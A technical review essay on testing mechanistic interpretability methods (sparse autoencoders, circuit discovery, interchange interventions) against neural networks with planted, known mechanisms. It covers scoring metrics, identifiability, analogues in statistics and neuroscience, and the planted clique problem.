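# Validating mechanism-discovery methods on models with planted ground truth

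## Why researchers plant known mechanisms in models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is limited because nobody wrote source code for the neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and leaves no record of the procedure they implement. When an interpretability method returns a diagram of connected parts or a list of several thousand concepts, researchers have no known correct answer to check it against.

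One way to validate a mechanism-discovery method is to test it on a model whose mechanism is already known. An experimenter chooses a computation, a set of features or a rule (the planted mechanism) and builds a network or a generator of artificial data that contains it (the ground-truth model). The method recovers the planted mechanism if its output on this model matches it, apart from differences that the experimenter declared irrelevant in advance.

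### What the methods look for

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two terms to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. a(l) comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at a single position. The running sum h is called the residual stream. The model then turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input.

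Given the prompt "The capital city of France is", a good model gives a high probability to "Paris". Its activations must somewhere encode that the country is France. A variable represented this way is called a feature, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by using nearly perpendicular directions, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

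To find the directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation h from a few active units. With f for the vector of unit activities and ĥ for the rebuilt activation, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers interpret each unit's direction as a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate the unit most. The full list of directions is called a dictionary.

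A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. A simple circuit for the capital-city prompt might consist of a head that carries the country from the word "France" to the end of the sentence and an MLP that turns a country into its capital. Real circuits are more complicated. Rai and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 Small that uses 26 of the model's 144 heads to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

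Researchers search for circuits by intervening on parts of the network. In an ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value from another input, and see what changes. If the component's normal activations lie on a circle, however, their average lies at the centre, where the network has never operated, so any damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of information. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input while giving a component the value it takes on another. For example, if an attention head carries the country, inserting its value from "The capital city of Italy is" into a run on "The capital city of France is" should move the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome". To measure a candidate circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and test how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's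 output.

### Why indirect evidence falls short

Without known mechanisms to check against, researchers have judged results by indirect signs, and readable labels are among the most persuasive. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation for each SAE unit, which was scored on how well it picked out the words that activated the unit. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score alone cannot show that an SAE has found something learned. The labels may still be accurate, because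 units from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. But a label such as "the word France" doesn't explain how a model produces "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

Good reconstruction is also an unreliable guide to whether a method has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on a real model, Llama 3 8B, that differed only in their random starting point. The two shared 30% of their features, so they cannot both be complete lists of what the model represents.

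Faithfulness ought to be stronger evidence, since it comes from intervening on the network, but ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs that reach the components inside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less well with the full model's answers on new prompts. In small transformers with known circuits, a circuit that matched the model less well on new prompts sometimes scored higher than the known one. When the researchers restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits for 100 of the wrong rankings, 96 reversed, so the altered inputs were at least part of the cause. The experiment did not measure how much of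 the true mechanism either circuit contained, and a circuit can match a model's behaviour without matching its mechanism.

Interventions can also mislead by altering the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of an activation had this effect.

Some studies instead use circuits that human analysts have already published. *MechRL* (2026), for example, counts how many of the published components a discovered circuit contains, on the grounds that people found them independently of the method under test. This is a useful cross-check, but published circuits are poor ground truth because the analysts also relied on ablations and judgement. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit for completing Python documentation strings reproduced the full model's answers only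 34% of the time, and three of the four automated methods they tested did slightly better on average. The target circuit is also unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that one common discovery method returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that define the behaviour.

### Parameter recovery, plasmodes and a microprocessor

Other fields faced the same problem earlier. A psychologist who fits a model of learning to people's choices estimates a learning rate that nobody can observe directly. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend a test called parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate choices with known parameter values, fit the model to those choices, and compare the fitted values with the true ones. Their example is a player who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines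 that pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The model has a learning rate and a parameter β, which sets how consistently the player picks the machine that has looked better so far. Across 1,000 simulated players, the fitted values matched the true ones fairly well, but the estimates of β were good only between about 1 and 10, and outside that range the estimates of the learning rate were also worse. Very large values of β all produce nearly the same choices, so a researcher cannot infer from the choices which value produced them. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* points out that a procedure can fail this test and still yield realistic-looking results on real data. Wilson and Collins warn that even a successful test shows only how well the procedure works in the best case, because the mind is probably far more complex than the model that generated the simulated choices.

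Statisticians have a partial answer to that worry in plasmodes. The term goes back to Cattell and Jaspers, and now usually means a real data set about which the analyst knows part of the truth. *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios* describes the trade-off between simulations, which have a known truth but little realism, and real data, which are realistic but lack a known truth. Gadbury, Xiang and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Statistical Methods Using Plasmode Data Sets*, made plasmodes from measurements of 31,042 genes in rats. They divided the control animals at random into two groups, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. Then they added effects of realistic size to between 5% and 20% of the genes and ran 15 statistical methods on the result. Apart from two methods that overestimate by design, most overestimated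 the share of unaffected genes when the true share was 80% and underestimated it when the true share was 90%. Testing only one of these values would have misled an analyst about the direction of the error.

Data with no planted effect are as informative as data with one. Researchers can make such data from a clinical trial by shuffling the treatment labels, as *Missing Data in Randomized Clinical Trials for Weight Loss* does. This removes any treatment effect and keeps everything else about the data. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of data to study bias audits that look for interactions, meaning combinations of identities that a language model treats differently from what each identity alone would predict. On 150 data sets without interactions, a common criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups, and the researchers' own method flagged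 0.09. When they planted interactions of known size, their method recovered 84% of them, and the common criterion with a repaired significance test recovered 32%.

The closest precedent for the work on neural networks comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from its 3,510 transistors to its registers and arithmetic unit, and a simulator gives the state of every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the opening moments of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

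Jonas and Kording broke a chip's transistors one at a time, much as a researcher ablates the components of a network. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 186 others each stopped exactly one game. The transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game, so a researcher who concluded from these results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. Other methods did little better. The switching rates of a few transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, as the firing rate of a neuron in the visual system might, but those transistors were not directly related to brightness. An analysis of influence between regions of the chip got some connections right but, in Pitfall, missed an obvious one from the accumulator to the registers.

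These results resemble published findings about brains, and we can tell they are misleading only because we know how the chip works. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic, small and has one type of transistor. They also concede that breaking transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, so the poor results are partly due to the choice of games as behaviours. They also had no numerical score. They judged that their findings fell well short of a textbook account of the processor, but how far short is open to dispute.

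### Planting in data, in weights and in behaviour

Jonas and Kording could use a machine that engineers had already designed, but researchers who study neural networks have to plant a known mechanism themselves. Where they plant it determines what they know about the model afterwards.

The easiest place to plant a mechanism is the training data. The experimenter composes examples in which a chosen pattern determines the right answer, then trains a network on them. But the network can reach the right answers in another way. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with images in which objects at the centre and objects at the edge were both meant to matter. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A method that pointed to the edge alone would have been right about this network, but would have been marked wrong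 if judged by the design of the data. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information. The problem does not arise when the planted data go straight into the method, as when a researcher gives an SAE artificial activations built from a chosen dictionary, because the test doesn't depend on what another network has learned.

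Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the weights by hand. Their network names the dominant colour in an image. A few units that compute ReLU(x), the larger of x and zero, can check whether a pixel's red value equals a target R, giving I_R = 1 if it does and 0 if not. With similar checks for green and blue, the expression

ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

equals 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Since the designers wrote every step, they know which pixels matter. They read the test in one direction only: failure shows that a method is not dependable across networks of this kind, and a pass does not show that it is. The obvious cost is realism, because weights that a person has chosen may look nothing like weights that training has produced. Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers, and InterpBench, a set of semi-synthetic transformers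 with specified circuits, apply the same idea to language-model architectures.

To plant a behavioural rule, an experimenter fine-tunes an existing language model, for example to answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions rain. The experimenter can then use new prompts to check that the model follows this rule and not a similar one, such as giving the wrong answer for every kind of weather. These checks cannot show which attention heads and MLPs implement the rule, so the model can be used to test methods that describe the rule in words, but not methods that identify a circuit.

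### The steps of a validation study

1. Specify what the method must recover, and which differences do not count. Two dictionaries that list the same directions in a different order are the same answer.
2. Check that recovery is possible. This calls for identifiability, meaning that only one explanation, up to the declared differences, fits everything the method can observe. It also calls for a strong enough signal. Below an information-theoretic threshold no procedure can find the planted structure, and below a computational threshold no known fast algorithm can.
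3. Build the ground-truth model and confirm that it uses the planted mechanism. High accuracy is not enough, as the image classifier shows. Interventions on the planted parts should change the output in the way the design predicts.
4. Run the method without access to the answer. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, did this for a model of people's judgements about humanitarian aid, by keeping the planted preferences of a synthetic population out of the training objective and fixing sixteen checks beforehand.
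5. Run the comparisons that give the score a scale. A null control, with random components or nothing planted, shows what chance alone achieves. An oracle baseline, which receives part of the planted answer, shows the best score attainable.
6. Score the output over a range of difficulties, and decide what the result implies for networks in which nobody planted anything.

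## Specifying what must be recovered and how to score it

XOR is a function of two inputs, A and B, that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An experimenter who plants XOR in a network can write it as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). The two programs agree on all four possible inputs but compute different intermediate values. A method that identifies the function as XOR is right in both cases but does not distinguish between the programs. Whether that counts as recovery depends on what the experimenter wanted to test, so the experimenter has to choose the target before choosing a method or score.

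### Five possible targets

| Target | Planted answer | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | A list of vectors | Mean correlation coefficient |
| Feature firings | The features that are active on each input | F1 |
| Circuit | The nodes or edges that carry out the computation | Precision and recall, or AUROC |
| Variables of an algorithm | Intermediate values and their location in the network | Interchange intervention accuracy |
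| Input-output rule | A statement of which output follows from which input | Agreement on new inputs |

A method can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. An SAE has an encoder, which determines the active units on each input, and a decoder, which holds the units' directions. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the directions in a trained decoder as a control. The shuffled SAE has the same set of directions as the original, so it does equally well on any score that ignores their order. But each unit now has the direction of a different feature from the one it fires for.

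Similarly, recovering a circuit does not always identify the algorithm it implements. A circuit-discovery method could find every edge of the XOR network without revealing which of the two programs those edges implement. Finding the input-output rule requires even less knowledge of the network's internals, since anyone can do so by trying the four inputs.

### Scoring features

Suppose the planted dictionary contains N directions d₁, …, d_N and the method returns L directions w₁, …, w_L, all of length 1. The order of each list is arbitrary, so the experimenter must pair up their entries before comparing them. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) gives the example of two independent variables that a method recovers perfectly but lists in reverse order. The average correlation between entries in the same position is then zero.

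The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the best one-to-one pairing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations for testing SAEs, define it as

MCC = (1/K) · max Σ |w_j · d_i|, with K = min(L, N)

The sum runs over the K pairs, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. Each term is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions in a pair, which is 1 if they lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Other studies replace the cosine with the correlation between a planted variable and a recovered one over a sample of inputs. This compares the variables' values rather than their directions.

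A search through enough random directions will turn up a fairly good match by luck. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed target has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.1 for d = 100. The cosine exceeds 0.34 about once in 4,000 draws, so among 3,200 random directions, at least one is more likely than not to exceed it. The best match among them averages about 0.35. That average is slightly higher if opposite directions also count as matches, as they do in the MCC. The rough formula √(2 ln m / d), where m is the number of directions, gives 0.40 here, which is a little too high, but it does show that the chance level rises slowly with m and falls as d grows.

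Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) derived the corresponding result for correlations in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. With m recovered variables and n samples, pure noise scores roughly √(2 ln m / n). For 4,096 variables, this is 0.24 with 300 samples and 0.04 with 10,000. In one of their simulations, with half as many recovered variables as samples, noise scored 0.83. Chance scores depend heavily on the size of the test, so an experimenter should score random directions or random values in a test of exactly the same size.

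An MCC well above chance can still be misleading. The formula averages over matched pairs only, so a method that recovers one of ten planted features perfectly and returns nothing else gets a perfect score. The experimenter should report separately how many planted features have a good match. Correlation between planted variables can also inflate the MCC. If two features nearly always fire together, a unit that tracks their sum correlates strongly with each of them. Joshi and colleagues proved that the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between planted variables does, even if every recovered variable is a mixture of all the planted ones. They also found that the MCC can understate recovery. When they encoded each planted variable jointly in several recovered ones, as an angle can be encoded in its sine and cosine, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of recovered variables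 per planted one rose from two to ten, even though no information about the planted variables was lost.

For firings, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each SAE unit to the planted feature with the closest direction and treat the unit as a detector of that feature. Precision is the share of the unit's firings on which the feature was active, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the unit caught. F1 combines them:

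F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The chance level of F1 depends on how common a feature is. A unit that fires on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's frequency. Base frequencies in SynthSAEBench range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, so this useless unit would have an F1 of 0.57 on the most common feature and 0.001 on the rarest. An average F1 therefore needs a baseline computed for the same mix of frequencies.

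### Scoring circuits and variables

Rarity matters even more for circuits. Suppose a model has 100 edges, 5 of which belong to the planted circuit, and a method flags 80% of the real edges and 10% of the others. On average it reports 4 real edges and 9.5 false ones, so its precision is

4 / (4 + 9.5) ≈ 0.30

About 70% of the reported edges are wrong, even though the error rates seem acceptable. If the model had 1,000 edges and the true circuit still had 5, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%.

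Many methods give each edge a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise such scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). At the level of edges, it is the probability that a randomly chosen real edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge:

AUROC = P(s_real > s_other) + ½ P(s_real = s_other)

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the method in the example gives flagged edges a score of 1 and all others 0, its AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 0.85 for both the model with 100 edges and the model with 1,000. This makes the AUROC useful for comparing models of different sizes, but it hides the large number of false edges flagged in the larger one. A study that reports AUROC should also report precision.

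Researchers use interchange interventions to score claims about where a network stores an algorithm's variables. For example, a method might claim that a certain neuron holds the value of A OR B in the program (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). On the input (0, 0), the program outputs 0. Setting A OR B to 1, its value on the input (1, 0), while leaving A AND B at 0 changes the program's output to 1. If the claim is right, copying the neuron's activation from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) should also change the network's output from 0 to 1. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions on which the network and the program give the same output.

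### When several explanations fit

All these scores compare a method's answer with the planted one. The comparison is unfair if the method had no way of telling the planted answer from a different one. Joshi and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let z be the planted variables, g the process that turns them into the data, and f the method. The method identifies z up to a class of transformations G if

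f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in G

If G contains only reorderings and rescalings, the method must recover each variable separately. If it contains all invertible linear maps plus a shift, the method may return mixtures of the variables, as long as the mixing can be undone. If it contains invertible non-linear functions of single variables, the method may distort each variable but not mix it with others.

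The class that a method can achieve depends on its evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet would separate them. The paper applies the same reasoning to an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input. One solution might have a unit for speech and a unit for music. Another could blend the two units in any invertible way and undo the blending before the decoder. Its reconstruction would be exactly as good, so low reconstruction error is not evidence for the unblended units. A sparsity penalty can rule out the blends, but only under conditions from the theory of sparse dictionaries.

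Mechanistic interpretability has stronger evidence than reconstruction does, because researchers can intervene on any part of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this evidence is enough to single out one explanation. They trained MLPs on logic gates, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and check each one. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR perfectly.

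They first looked for circuits by testing every sub-network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Then they went through each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that the units' activations could represent. They accepted a gate only if it was consistent with the network, meaning that translating the activations into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gave the same result as running the network and then translating. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

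They also searched in the opposite direction, from programs to neurons. Formulas of limited depth built from AND, OR and NOT can express XOR in 56 ways. For two of these formulas, they tried every group of neurons that might hold the intermediate values and kept only mappings with an IIA of 1. Both formulas had such mappings, 159 in total, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with programs. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. These figures are undercounts because the researchers left out circuits that used 70% or more of the network. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209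 valid circuits in its last few layers. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

The circuit counts probably overstate the number of real rivals. The researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, so two circuits may differ only by a connection that does almost nothing. XOR also has just four distinct inputs, so a test has few cases that could tell circuits apart. The number of explanations fell significantly as the researchers trained networks on more gates at once, up to four, so richer behaviour does seem to rule out some explanations. The finding about programs doesn't depend on these counts. Two incompatible programs had perfect IIA in the same network, so perfect IIA cannot establish which of them the network runs.

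This matters for planted models too, because a network built to run one XOR program might also pass every test for the other. A method that reported the other program would then meet every available standard but fail to match the planted answer. Before attributing the mismatch to the method, the experimenter should check the ground-truth model for rival explanations, by exhaustive search if the model is small enough.

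Méloux and colleagues consider several replies to their result. The most permissive is the pragmatic one, that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control the network. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions work through dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues answered, in part, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues against the pragmatic reply, on the grounds that success on today's tests is a guide to new situations only if the tests have ruled out explanations that would fail in those situations. It cites probes built on SAE features, which failed when the data changed. The pragmatic reply is still usable in a planted test, but the experimenter would then score predictions about new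 inputs and interventions instead of whether the method had found the planted program.

Another reply is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Preferring the simplest one did not help in these experiments because sparsity never identified a single best explanation, and the researchers doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, or in combining several criteria. It is also possible that no criterion will be enough, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The researchers respond to the objection that small networks are a special case by saying that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

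### How flexible alignment maps make the test trivial

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in groups of neurons, but a large network may spread a variable over a whole layer. To find it, researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activation h into new coordinates φ(h). They replace some of these coordinates with their values from another input, convert back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish its computation. If the network responds to these interventions as the algorithm would, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains φ to maximize this agreement, usually restricting φ to rotations.

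Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that satisfies five premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
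- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because φ can act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, φ can map that activation to whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. Since every output is reachable, φ⁻¹ can map any combination of swapped coordinates to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. This works however the network itself computes the answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an old worry in philosophy, that on a loose enough definition every physical system implements every computation. Causal and counterfactual requirements, which philosophers had hoped would remove the worry, do not remove it if the translation between system and computation is unconstrained.

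The theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences like the one about Mary and John that GPT-2 Small completes. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear φ, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

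The theorem no longer applies if φ is restricted to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored almost perfectly only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. But restricting φ this way means assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly, and a test that relies on this assumption will miss variables encoded in another way. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, linear maps scored much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, while non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. For an ordinary trained network, the researchers found no principled way to choose between the two results. In a ground-truth model, the experimenter can know how the network encodes the variable and can check whether a given restriction lets the method find it.

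Testing on new kinds of input is another useful restriction. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A lookup table has no entries for names outside its training set. The experimenter can also easily add a null control by running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights.

Even linear maps can make an unused feature appear to control a model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". An added neuron records the subject's gender but feeds into nothing. Suppose this neuron equals −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and a second coordinate, which does control the verb, equals −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). Replacing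 the component of "the man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of "the woman" gives (0, 1), which makes the verb plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. In real language models, DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found false features of this kind in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

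### Declaring equivalences before the test

An experimenter who reads a method's answer first will be tempted to excuse its errors as harmless differences. Experimenters can avoid this by writing down in advance which differences from the planted mechanism do not count as errors. Some do not count because no method could detect them, and whether the others count depends on what the explanation is for.

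- Order. Renumbering the features of a dictionary, or the hidden units of a network together with their weights, changes nothing.
- Scale. A feature with activity f and direction w contributes f·w to an activation, and so does a feature with activity f/c and direction c·w, for any positive c. A negative c is another matter. SAE activities are usually never negative, so a unit that points the wrong way is a real error, though the absolute value in the MCC forgives it.
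- Mixtures within a group. If the planted answer is a subspace, such as a plane in which activations move around a circle, any pair of axes for that plane is correct.
- Redundant variables. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Because R depends on T, and V = IR, a method that returns only T and I has lost nothing. None of the scores they examined could recognise this in general, so the experimenter has to list the acceptable subsets.
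- Rewritten programs. The experimenter must say whether the two XOR programs count as one answer or two.

For circuits and algorithms, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a precise format for the declaration. An alignment divides the network's variables into one group for each variable of the algorithm, plus one group of leftovers. It also gives a rule for computing each algorithm variable's value from the values in its group. If the network is rewritten exactly and invertibly, the alignment carries over to the rewritten network.

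How exactly a method must recover the features depends on how they will be used. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a method that supplies inputs to a linear classifier need only recover the features up to an invertible linear mixture, because classes that were linearly separable remain so after mixing. Steering a model's behaviour may require recovering the right subspace for a concept, and editing a single fact requires recovering the individual feature.

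The score should ignore the same differences that the declaration allows. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the MCC. The strong version allows only reordering and rescaling. The weak version first fits a linear map between the recovered and true variables, so it also accepts linear mixtures. The strong version would unfairly fail a method that is only meant to find the right subspace. For a method meant to find individual features, the weak version is too lenient, because the method could pass without finding any.

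Rewritten programs are the hardest differences to specify, because the same computation can be written in many ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test compares two networks without a description of either program. It makes altered versions of each network that preserve its mechanism, and measures how well a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. If a network resembles its own altered versions no more than it resembles the other network, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

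Sun and Toneva tried this on six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They hard-coded each program as a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. So congruity can separate broad strategies, but the experimenter still has to decide whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are the same mechanism. For pretrained models, the test is not fully independent of earlier analyses, because Sun and Toneva made the altered versions by changing components that those analyses had placed outside the circuit. Any mistake in those circuits therefore affects the result.

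Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want a similar discipline for all interpretability research that makes causal claims. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a good score does not by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the cause. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on identification assumptions, and eight offered a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without clearly separating it from the assumptions behind the causal claim. Two coders then reviewed 30 papers and also found no such section, but they read only abstracts and basic details, which reveal little about the main text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, in which about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. Neither audit can establish how common the problem is across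 the field, but the case for stating assumptions does not depend on the exact figures.

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal. They also ask them to name the strategy that supports the claim, number the assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Planted models make some of these assumptions much easier to test. For example, an interchange intervention is good evidence for a pathway only if it does not activate a dormant one. Nobody can list all the pathways in a large pretrained model, but the builder of a small transformer can plant a dormant pathway and check whether the method mistakes it for the active one.

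## Whether a planted structure can be found at all

A method can fail on a ground-truth model because the planted mechanism leaves too faint a trace for any method to detect, or because finding it would take any computer too long. Statisticians and computer scientists study these two limits through planted problems, in which one person hides a structure in random data and another tries to find it. The standard example, the planted clique, doesn't involve neural networks, but it shows how far apart the two limits can be.

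### The planted clique

Suppose we toss a coin for each pair among n people to decide whether they know each other. The result is a random graph, written G(n, ½), in which the people are vertices and an edge joins each pair who know each other. We then pick k people at random and introduce them all to one another, so that they form a clique, a set of vertices in which every pair is joined. The task is to find these k people from the finished graph.

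Random graphs contain small cliques by chance. In a graph with n vertices, the largest has about 2 log₂ n vertices, according to Wein (2025) in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*. This size is the information-theoretic threshold. No amount of computation can reliably detect a planted clique smaller than this, but an exhaustive search will find a larger one because it is too big to have arisen by chance. The computational threshold is much higher, at about √n vertices. Between the two thresholds, no known algorithm finds the clique in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

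For n = 1,000,000, the thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. The formula behind the 40 is only accurate for very large graphs. The expected number of k-vertex cliques in a random graph is

C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k vertices. This gives about 130 cliques of 33 vertices and 0.0005 of 34, so the largest chance clique almost certainly has 33. A planted clique of 200 is therefore unmistakable once someone has found it. But looking for part of it by trying every set of 40 vertices would mean checking about 10¹⁹² sets.

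Faster algorithms look for statistical traces of the clique. Planting a clique adds about half of its edges, since the coin tosses had already produced the other half. The added edges raise the graph's total and give each clique member more edges than the average vertex. The table compares these increases with the random variation in a graph of a million vertices, measured in standard deviations (SD).

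| Clique size | Edges added | Relative to variation in the total | Extra edges per member | Relative to variation between vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9,950 | 0.03 SD | 100 | 0.2 SD |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.7 SD | 500 | 1 SD |
| 10,000 | 25 million | 71 SD | 5,000 | 10 SD |

Among a million vertices, the best-connected one has a number of connections about 5 SD above the mean by chance alone. Members of the 10,000-vertex clique are far above that, so listing the best-connected vertices finds them. Finding smaller cliques requires algorithms that combine weak evidence from many vertices. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, credit Deshpande and Montanari with an algorithm that recovers cliques of about 0.61√n vertices, or 607 here, in little more time than it takes to read the graph.

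The computational threshold is gradual, because more computing time makes it possible to find smaller cliques. One method is to guess four members of the clique and keep only the vertices joined to all four. If the guess is right, about 62,500 vertices remain, including the rest of the 200-vertex clique. The clique's size is then 0.78 times the square root of the number of remaining vertices, which is large enough for Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm. However, a random guess is right only about once in 6 × 10¹⁴ attempts, and the whole search takes roughly 10²⁴ steps, or n⁴. Kunisky and Mao lower the exponent for a clique of this relative size from 4 to about 3.25.

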